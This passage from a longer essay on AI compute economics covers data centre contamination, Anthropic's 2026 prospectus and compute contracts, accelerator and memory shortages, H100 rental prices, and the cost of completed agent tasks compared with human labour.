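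Dust in the drier parts of Texas mostly means more frequent filter changes. Wind-blown mineral dust is coarse, so filters catch it easily, and dry air keeps the salts in it from dissolving. Coastal sites in the Gulf states have a harder problem because dust, sea salt and humid air occur together. Operators there can keep most outside air away from the computers with closed liquid loops and outdoor dry coolers, like those at Colossus 2. Dust then settles on the coolers, and staff must wash it off before it blocks the airflow.

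Giving up outside-air cooling costs more. Han and colleagues cite reports that it saves 20–30% of a data centre's total electricity, but a modern site cannot save that much, because at a PUE of 1.2 everything apart from the computers uses only 17% of the electricity. If polluted air forced an operator to switch to a closed system and the PUE rose from 1.2 to 1.4, the extra electricity for each gigawatt of computing would cost about $140 million a year, or less than 2% of the hardware cost. If the site could not get more power, it would have to run fewer computers, and the illustrative gigawatt would support 4.2 million agents instead of 4.9 million.

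Contamination is therefore a running cost at nearly all sites. It can rule out a location next to a strong source of sulphur or chlorine if chemical filters would cost more than building elsewhere. Operators can already buy the filters and closed cooling systems they need, so contamination does not limit the number of agents that can run worldwide or the size of a frontier model.

Contamination is a bigger obstacle to an AI that has to run without human upkeep. People now change the filters, test the coolant and clean the connectors. To clean a connector, a robot would have to find one cable among hundreds of thousands, unplug it without disturbing its neighbours, inspect a surface narrower than a hair and plug the cable back in without letting in more dust. Sealing the servers in nitrogen, as Microsoft did in its undersea Natick experiment, keeps out dust and damp but also prevents technicians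 from reaching a server that fails for another reason.

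## Anthropic in 2026: buying computing capacity in a shortage

In 2026, even the richest AI companies struggled to get enough accelerators. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it sold shares to the public that autumn. It published the prospectus for the sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. US law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the figures in this one are more reliable than those in most announcements about AI infrastructure.

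Anthropic had plenty of money. At the end of June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves among non-bank companies. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, which would raise about $79 billion more before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

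### Where the computing money went

Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That spending was about 55% of revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that only $2.4 billion of it went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude took at most $0.6 billion, and that training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least $5.9 billion.

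Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". This is partly a choice, because the company runs all its chips as one shared pool and could have served more customers by doing less research, at the risk of falling behind with its next models.

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it used in early 2026 reflected forecasts from 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* presents the 80-fold figure as growth within the quarter, but in its own data annualised revenue rose only a little more than threefold, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the second quarter. Threefold growth every quarter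 compounds to about 80-fold in a year. Tenfold annual growth is equivalent to only 1.8-fold growth a quarter, so within three months demand would have been about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for.

Anthropic filled part of the gap with short-term purchases. The third-quarter column below shows the nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* minus the first-half figures.

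| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

About $5 billion of the third quarter's spending went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. If the premium were 50%, for example, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, and Anthropic would have paid $1.7 billion extra to get it quickly. The headline *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to these purchases, but the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*).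 Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the short-term purchases.

Anthropic could therefore raise its spending on computing by 76% in one quarter, but its capacity must have grown by less because much of the new supply cost more per unit.

### The Amazon and SpaceXAI agreements

Anthropic's main contracts differ in how firmly they bind it. The table uses the figures that Tom's Hardware took from the October filing.

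| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed TPUs) | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Default only |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Google's breach only |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Amazon's breach only |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Microsoft's breach or late delivery |
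| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Breach, late delivery or poor availability |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Breach, late delivery or failure to secure a site |

The Amazon agreement runs for ten years from May 2026. It is a take-or-pay contract, so Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion even if it leaves the chips idle. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon will lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity. Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, so some of the money Anthropic pays Amazon originally came from Amazon.

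In April 2026, Anthropic and Amazon announced a deal for up to 5 GW of capacity, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of the year. The minimum payment averages $11 billion a year, which would pay for less than 1.5 GW at Colossus 2's hardware costs. Amazon's Trainium chips may be cheaper, but Anthropic would probably have to pay far more than the minimum to use all 5 GW.

SpaceXAI, as SpaceX now calls its AI business, offered capacity much sooner. Under the first agreement, from May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the chips, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

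The maximum had risen to $84.5 billion by late September and to $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which it expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

The initial periods of these agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either side can end them with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left at the first chance, it would pay about $22 billion at the full rate from December to the end of June, less than a fifth of the maximum. While a contract runs, Anthropic pays the monthly fee even if it leaves chips idle. SpaceXAI trains its own Grok models and could also give notice, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

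Anthropic also depends on other rivals for computing capacity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that the company struggled to get enough from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. A supplier that needs the same chips for its own models may refuse to sell them even at a high price.

To depend less on these companies, Anthropic has begun to lease chips itself, under a plan it calls "Anthropic Direct", and put them in data centres that other firms build, power and operate. Cloud companies can't refuse to supply chips that Anthropic leases directly, but direct leasing doesn't increase the number of chips available. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic still warns of delays to power connections and shortages of chips and equipment.

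### Press totals and disclosed commitments

News reports have given very different totals for these contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, based on a confidential draft in September, added up Anthropic's agreements at that time with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and AMD. About 80% of that total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The remainder matches the combined value of the SpaceXAI and AMD deals, about $104.5 billion.

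On the day of the October filing, the financial news site MarketWatch estimated a total of up to $807 billion. This included deals signed since the draft, but IBTimes UK warns that it mixed minimum payments with maximums and estimates. Anthropic had left its own total blank.

Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the later amendment's figure, which covers purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Anthropic's total excludes another $150–175 billion that it expects to pay under agreements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Even so, the disclosed figure is larger than either press total.

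Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of these payments in the twelve months from October 2026, a little over half of the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. It expects to pay $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, which means an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. If computing still cost 55% of revenue, Anthropic would then need revenue of more than $210 billion a year, three times its third-quarter annual rate.

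### How the shortage reached users

Most of Anthropic's subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so when demand exceeds capacity, the company has to limit their use or let the service slow down. In August 2025 it added weekly limits to the existing limits on each five-hour session, mainly because a small number of people ran Claude Code almost continuously. Such limits matter far more with agents, which can use up an allowance while their owners are asleep.

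In March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekdays between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when offices in both Europe and the eastern United States are open. It expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would otherwise have avoided. For part of the same month, it also doubled allowances outside busy hours.

The peak period lasts 30 hours a week, or 18% of the time. A company that buys enough chips for the peak has many of them idle at night, unless it uses them for research. Moving an agent's work to the evening therefore lets the same hardware do more, and inconveniences the user little if nobody is waiting for the result. Work that needs a person's approval every half hour is much harder to move.

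The link between these rules and the supply of chips became clear on 6 May 2026, when Anthropic announced its first SpaceX agreement. With the new capacity, it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code that same day and ended the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, weeks after introducing it.

Delays in access to new models are weaker evidence of a shortage. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a few selected organisations in April 2026, but the reason it gave was the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. A chip shortage may also have made a wide release harder, but the delay alone can't show that.

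### Wafers, packaging and memory

Spending more could not quickly increase the supply of accelerators because each one depends on three scarce kinds of manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for nearly all leading accelerators. It prints them on silicon wafers 30 cm across, using its most advanced production lines, which also make processors for phones and computers. An H100's processor is so large that only about 60 fit on a wafer, and some of those have defects.

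In the next stage, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and its high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring, because ordinary circuit boards cannot carry enough connections between the two. TSMC has had to build separate factories for this work, and for much of 2023 and 2024 packaging capacity limited Nvidia's output more than the supply of processors did.

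The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They make thin memory chips, stack eight or more of them and connect the layers with thousands of vertical wires. A fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack.

The scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be finished. If TSMC could make processors for 12 million accelerators and package 11 million, but memory makers could equip only 10 million, then only 10 million would be finished and the extra processors would go into storage. Li and Bye could therefore estimate the number of future agents from the memory supply alone.

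High-bandwidth memory also takes production capacity away from other products. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of it needs about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A GB300 accelerator carries 288 GB, so its memory uses about as much wafer area as 864 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

AI companies can easily outbid laptop makers for this capacity. Colossus 2 cost about $81,000 per accelerator, including its share of the site. If high-bandwidth memory costs $15 per gigabyte, the memory in a GB300 costs about $4,300. Doubling that price would add only 5% to the cost of such a site. If the price of the memory in a $600 laptop rose from $50 to $150, the laptop would cost 17% more.

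In January 2026 TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by more than 60% in one quarter. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers. The price of the 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with hobbyists, rose from $120 in early 2025 to $205 by February 2026, which its maker blamed on memory prices. Servers without accelerators also became more expensive, including those on which agents run their software tools.

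SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, while TrendForce expects upward pressure on prices through 2027. SK Hynix knows its customers' orders better than outsiders do, but it also profits when buyers fear a long shortage and sign contracts early. New factories take two to three years to build, and makers are cautious after heavy losses from a glut in 2023. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, but it must then test the output with customers before the factory adds much to supply.

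Export controls split this market in two. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, and it added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not newer chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Chinese companies therefore rely more on domestic chips, such as Huawei's, and on data centres they rent abroad. US rental prices are a poor guide to what the same computing costs in China.

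### The price of renting an H100

Commoditisation should make computing hardware cheaper and easier to buy as it ages. The best way to test this is to track the price of a single chip, because an average across all accelerators mixes old models with new ones. Nvidia's H100 suits this test because it has been on the market since late 2022 and many companies rent it by the hour. Rents vary widely with the seller and the length of the contract, so only prices for the same kind of contract are comparable.

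In July 2023, Amazon's on-demand list price for a server with eight H100s was $98.32 an hour, or $12.29 per chip. In June 2025, Amazon cut the price by 44%, to about $6.90 per chip. Smaller companies charged much less, and they also lowered their prices as H100s became plentiful and Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips arrived.

Rents then rose on SemiAnalysis' index for one-year contracts, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. That is a 38% increase, even though the chip was half a year older. The index can't be joined to Amazon's prices, because Amazon charges far more for the freedom to stop at any time, but each series still compares the same chip under the same kind of contract.

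Anthropic's purchases suggest that capacity stayed expensive after March. Its first SpaceX deal comes to about $5.30 per chip-hour for the 325,000 chips. If 125,000 of them are Blackwells, each equal to two and a half H100s in raw computing power, the price is about $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour. That is 40% above the March index, though Anthropic was also paying for the right to end the deal early and for a very large cluster in one place. In November the company still said short-term capacity was significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts.

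The rent on an ageing chip therefore doesn't always fall when demand for its output rises. Newer chips normally push it down. If a GB300 produces eight times as much as an older chip and rents for $8 an hour, nobody should pay more than $1 an hour for the older one. But once the GB300s sell out, customers who still need capacity bid for the older chips, and the rent can rise to whatever the extra output is worth to them. Better software also pushes up the rent by letting the same H100 produce more tokens than it did in 2023.

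H100s have become an interchangeable commodity, with many sellers and published price indexes, but they have not become steadily cheaper. Commodity prices can still rise in a shortage, as oil prices do.

### How long a chip stays useful

At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run and cool an H100 costs about 13 cents an hour. An owner who has already paid for the chip can make money at any rent above the cost of electricity, repairs and space. At the rents of early 2026, few owners had reason to switch one off because it earned too little.

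A power shortage shortens the useful life of old hardware, unlike a chip shortage, which lengthens it. A GB300 produces eight times as much output as an H100 but needs only about 1.5 times as much site power (about 2.4 kW compared with 1.6 kW), so it produces about five times as much per watt. An operator that can buy GB300s but can't get more electricity should replace its H100s, even if they still work well.

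Accountants have to choose a server's lifetime in advance. Amazon has assumed five years for some of its servers since 2025, down from six. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic for AI chips, and that technology companies were overstating their profits. Suppose an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of a server and network. At $1.70 an hour, a year's rent is about $14,900, which would cover that cost in 2.7 years, excluding running costs. At $2.35 an hour, it would take 1.9 years. Burry's shorter lifetime would have left many owners with a loss at the lower rent, but the rise in rents in early 2026 went against his prediction of rapid decline.

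Lenders have to judge resale values as well. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders could still lose $11 billion.

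The lenders evidently did not want to rely on the resale value alone. An analyst at KBRA, a credit rating agency, thinks Google's TPUs are harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer companies have software that runs on them. Rents for Nvidia's H100 are therefore a poor guide to the value of the TPUs, Anthropic's largest group of leased chips.

### A passing shortage or a lasting one

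High prices have repeatedly led memory manufacturers to build too much capacity. Anthropic's contracts could contribute to another glut, because suppliers can invest more confidently when a customer has promised to pay for years. Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, from about 150% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that large customers have begun to limit their engineers' spending on AI, and that some are switching to their own tools. If demand levels off just as the new factories open, Anthropic will owe money for capacity it can't fill, and rents for old chips could fall quickly.

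One argument that the shortage will last is that better models can create new demand for the same chips. An hour on an H100 is worth more if it produces a working program than if it produces an unreliable paragraph. Anthropic tells investors that future demand will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Its own research adds to this demand. That research used about two thirds of the company's computing budget in the first half of 2026 and does not depend on how many people subscribe to Claude. If demand for tokens kept growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year.

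That gap can't keep widening for long, because customers' budgets don't grow tenfold a year. Higher prices or quotas would curb use before the gap grew much wider. Slower growth in Anthropic's revenue could reflect either weaker demand or a shortage of chips, which limits how much the company can sell. The evidence supports a shortage that lasts at least into 2027, but SK Hynix's date of 2030 depends on demand that nobody can yet measure.

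Once new memory factories are in full production, the rental price of the H100 should help to show what caused the 2026 shortage. If the price falls while AI use keeps growing, the shortage was mainly a delay in manufacturing. If the price holds up for a chip that is by then five or six years old, demand is growing as fast as factories can be built.

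## The price of a finished task: cheaper tokens, longer runs

AI companies pay for chips, buildings and electricity largely by selling tokens. Their customers pay per token or through a subscription with a limited allowance, but they want finished work, such as a repaired program. Tokens from a model of any given quality have become much cheaper since 2023, while agents have begun to use far more of them on each task. The cost of a finished task depends on both trends and on how often the agent succeeds.

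### Working out the cost

The simplest estimate is:

**expected cost per finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate**

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and the customer pays for both. The table compares two imaginary agents on the same task:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
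| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 20 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 |
| Cost per attempt | $10 | $20 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per finished task | $20 | $25 |
| Cost if a person checks every attempt for $25 | $70 | $56 |

The newer agent's tokens are 80% cheaper and it fails less often, but it uses ten times as many tokens, so a finished task costs 25% more.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that detecting failures costs nothing. Real failures are often not independent. If an agent always succeeds at half of a firm's tasks and always fails at the rest, its success rate is 50%, but retrying the failed tasks doesn't help. The firm pays for one attempt at each easy task and wastes money on the hard ones until it gives up.

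Checking usually costs money too. The last row includes the cost of a programmer who spends 15 minutes checking each result, at $100 an hour. The newer agent is then cheaper, because it fails less often and so needs fewer checks. It is cheaper whenever a check costs more than $6.67, or four minutes of the programmer's time. A firm that has to check an agent's work has good reason to pay for a more reliable model.

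### Different tokens, different prices

A single price per token is also a simplification. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured what coding agents spent on five software repairs, at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At the lowest thinking effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the bill, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill. These shares imply that an output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached input token.

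At the highest effort, the cached share rose to 94%, which made the average token about a quarter cheaper. The cost of a longer run can therefore grow more slowly than its token count.

More effort can also make a finished task cheaper. With the original bug report, the agents completed one of the repairs only 47% of the time at low effort, compared with 99% at higher effort. Low effort needed about 2.1 attempts per success, so higher effort was worthwhile if each attempt cost less than about twice as much. Better-structured instructions also raised the success rate to almost 100%. On three of the other four tasks, the agents nearly always succeeded, so extra effort could improve little. On the fourth, they sometimes failed whichever instructions they received.

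The choice of model affects cost much more. At October 2026 list prices, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) puts the average cost of a data-analysis task at $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with a GLM model from China. Having several agents work together multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

If checking were free, GLM would cost less per finished task than Astra even if it succeeded only 1% of the time. If each result costs $10 to check and Astra succeeds 90% of the time, GLM would need to succeed about 49% of the time to match Astra's cost per finished task, even though GLM's tokens cost almost nothing.

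### Three measurements of falling prices

Epoch AI's most recent study, by Emberson and Roodman, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, using any model, reasoning setting or token budget. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the result as a 13-fold annual fall in cost.

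In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives a cost of $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, about 725 times less. In this example the price fell roughly 85-fold a year, which is far from the study's average.

The decline also slows. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report on the study, puts it at 66% a quarter at first and 32% after two years. These rates equal annual declines of about 75-fold and less than fivefold. Roodman and Bye apply the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data begin in 2023, so the earlier part is an extrapolation.

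*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and by a factor of almost 32 for higher-performance models. It also found that reaching the best score still costs more and more. On some benchmarks, much of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. Both trends can hold at once because the test runs that set a new record each year are not the ones that have become cheap.

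*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026, revised in November), a study of 21,024 list prices, reports the slowest decline. When Zhu tracked individual models from January 2025 to July 2026, their prices fell by only 7% a year. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price, so Zhu also estimated the price of a given capability across the whole market. That fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

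Half of this decline came in two months of 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. He found no decline from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide. H100 rents rose during part of that period, so a chip shortage may have contributed, but his price data are not enough to establish the cause.

Zhu's evidence on the cost of completed tasks is much weaker. One series rises by about 36% a year, another more than doubles and a third falls by 38%. They cover different months, and every interval includes zero. Zhu measured how many tokens each model used only once, in summer 2026, and applied that measurement to all the earlier months. He has since withdrawn the per-task result from his first version. His study therefore doesn't show whether the cost of finished work rose or fell.

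| Study | What it measures | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | −92% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark performance | −80% to −90% |
| Zhu | List price of the same model, per token | −7% |
| Zhu | List price of the same capability, per token | −40% |
| Zhu | List price × tokens per task, adjusted for capability | Unclear |

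If a model answers correctly with a tenth of the tokens, the cost in the first row falls but the price per token in the fourth does not. Epoch AI also tracks the cheapest option, while Zhu estimates prices across the market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options are in Zhu's per-task data, so his results cannot refute the 13-fold figure.

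Benchmarks may exaggerate the price decline in all these studies. If test questions leak into training data, a small, cheap model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check gave results consistent with such leaks. Without those six, his central estimate is that the price of a given capability falls by only about 30% a year. A multiple-choice question is also far shorter than an agent's day of work, so a 13-fold fall in its cost may not carry over to long tasks.

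### Ord's argument about hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines how cost changes as agents take on longer tasks. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that an agent completes half the time. Ord divides the cost of running an agent on a task of that length by the number of hours a person would need. If the horizon is two hours and each attempt costs $30, the agent costs $15 per human hour, or $30 per hour of finished work because half the attempts fail.

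By Ord's figures, models grew about 4,000 times larger over seven years and generated about 100,000 times more tokens per task. Together, these changes would have raised the cost per task 400-million-fold without the large efficiency gains over the same period. If tasks become three times longer each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows sixfold each year instead, the hourly cost doubles annually, and an agent that starts at $10 an hour would cost more than a worker paid $100 an hour in a little over three years.

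Ord has also described agents' reliability in terms of a half-life. In this model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, so long tasks are costly even if the price per hour stays constant. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. The table assumes that an attempt costs $5 per hour of human work it covers, and that a person costs $100 an hour.

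| Task length | Success rate | Agent's cost per finished task | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | $7 | $100 |
| 2 hours | 50% | $20 | $200 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $80 | $400 |
| 8 hours | 6% | $640 | $800 |
| 12 hours | 1.6% | $3,840 | $1,200 |

The agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 8.6 hours. Cutting token prices by 90% would raise that limit to 15 hours, but doubling the agent's horizon to four hours would raise it to 17. For long tasks, a modest gain in reliability therefore helps more than a very large price cut.

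Dividing the work helps even more. If someone can check the eight-hour task in four two-hour parts, the agent has to repeat only the part that failed, and the expected cost drops from $640 to $80. This works for a program with good tests at each stage, but less well for a research project whose first mistake shows only at the end.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly responds to another of Ord's essays, about reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord argues that it helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, but longer outputs add to the cost each time the model is used.

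He also estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because it relies on slopes read from a few published charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Better training methods could also have improved the returns since then.

The more important objection is that Ord's hourly costs come from models that were the best available when they were released, so they leave out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The total cost fell about threefold, even though these figures imply that the price per output token almost tripled.

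Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given AI ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI adds that the trend might slow, because very small models may never make good agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle.

Ord describes what an ability costs when it is new, and Epoch AI describes how that cost falls afterwards. The newest abilities can therefore become more expensive each year while every older one becomes cheaper. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by Epoch AI's Ben Cottier, also treats these as two trends in tension. If a person could do the $50,000 job for $4,000, the agent would become competitive after about 13 months if its cost fell tenfold each year, or 19 months if it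 fell fivefold. If the agent's starting cost for the next ability were ten times higher relative to a person's, the wait would be a year longer at the tenfold rate.

A chip shortage can lengthen the delay by keeping the price of frontier models high, but Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to quickly match today's best.

### What an agent costs beside an employee

For short tasks, agents are already far cheaper than people. On METR's figures, GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which works out at about $3.70 per million. At that price, each attempt at the hour-long task costs between $0.37 and $3.70. Even if half the attempts fail, a finished task costs less than a tenth of a $100 hourly wage.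 If a person spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, the cost rises to between $51 and $57, nearly all of it for the person's time.

An agent that runs without pause costs more. At the 50 tokens per second used earlier for the gigawatt site, it writes 180,000 tokens in an hour. At $50 per million output tokens, the highest list price in *Same Context, Different Agents*, those tokens cost $9. If output is about half the bill, as it was with Kimi K3, the hour costs about $18 in total. The agent's electricity for that hour would cost less than 2 cents at the illustrative site.

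Running this agent day and night would cost about $13,000 a month, compared with $16,800 for an employee who works 168 hours at $100 an hour. The cheapest model on the list would reduce the agent's cost to about $100 a month. Most agents pause while their software tools run, which lowers the bill.

### Firms that limit their spending

Many companies discovered these costs in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI moved some business customers from fixed subscriptions to payment per token, so heavier use meant a higher bill. Uber used up its annual AI budget within four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* reports that Walmart also capped use of an in-house agent.

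Apple set a higher limit in November. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* reports that it was $200 a day for engineers and possibly $25 for other staff. The table converts daily limits to monthly totals, assuming 21 working days a month, and shows how much labour the same money would buy at $100 an hour.

| Company | Limit per employee | Per month | Equivalent labour |
|---|---|---|---|
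| Apple, engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 | 42 hours |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | $2,000 | 20 hours |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per tool | $1,500 | 15 hours |
| PMG, a US media agency | $50 a day | $1,050 | 10.5 hours |
| Some other companies | $250 or $500 a month | $250–500 | 2.5–5 hours |

At $18 an agent-hour, Apple's limit would cover one agent for about 11 hours a day, and Uber's would cover one for about 83 hours a month. An engineer at Apple could use an agent through most of the working day, but could not leave several running overnight on the most expensive model. The caps restrict long unattended work much more than occasional questions.

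These limits don't prove that the agents cost more than they were worth, because a cap can cut waste without cutting useful work. Amazon, for example, closed a ranking of employees' token use because some had been running pointless tasks to climb it. SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 business customers and found that most now have AI budgets, but it considers Meta and Uber unrepresentative because typical companies spend far less.

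Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect token use with a 25% increase in useful features, according to Newsbomb's *«Φτιάξαμε ένα τέρας»*. A manager can see the token bill every month, but the value of the extra code may take much longer to appear, if it appears at all. A firm may therefore limit an agent even when its work is worth more than it costs.

Other companies changed models instead of giving up the work. Microsoft cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third and made OpenAI's models the default for coding. Google was short of computing capacity and restricted Meta's access to Gemini, a problem that a larger budget would not have solved. Meta then asked its staff to save tokens.

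Digiday also presents the argument that AI is probably as cheap as it will ever be, because investors' money keeps prices low. Anthropic's accounts cast some doubt on this, because the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on computing for paying customers. Anthropic still has to pay for research and could raise prices if competition weakened, but cheaper models from rivals would limit the increase.

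### When cost rules out a capable agent

A firm won't use an agent for a job it can do if the agent's expected cost, including checks and the damage from missed errors, exceeds what a person would charge. For work that nobody would have paid a person to do, the limit is the value of the result. An agent that finds a $50 saving for $80 is too expensive, even if an accountant would have charged $300. A monthly budget can also prevent useful work if the firm spends it before the most valuable task arrives.

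Falling prices can be a reason to wait. If the cost of a given ability drops by 47% a quarter, a firm that postpones a non-urgent job for three months pays about half as much. Delaying urgent work may cost more than the tokens, so companies will pay high prices for a frontier agent to repair a failed payment system, but leave tidying old code until a cheaper model can do it.

The cost of human checking falls much more slowly. If each check costs $25 and the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a finished task would cost $31 even if tokens were free, and it would still cost $25 if the agent never failed. That cost is acceptable for a task that takes a person a day, but not for one that takes ten minutes. Cheaper tokens can lower the cost of such short tasks only if the agent or another program can also do the checking.

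## Open-weight models on a single machine: what cheap hardware can run
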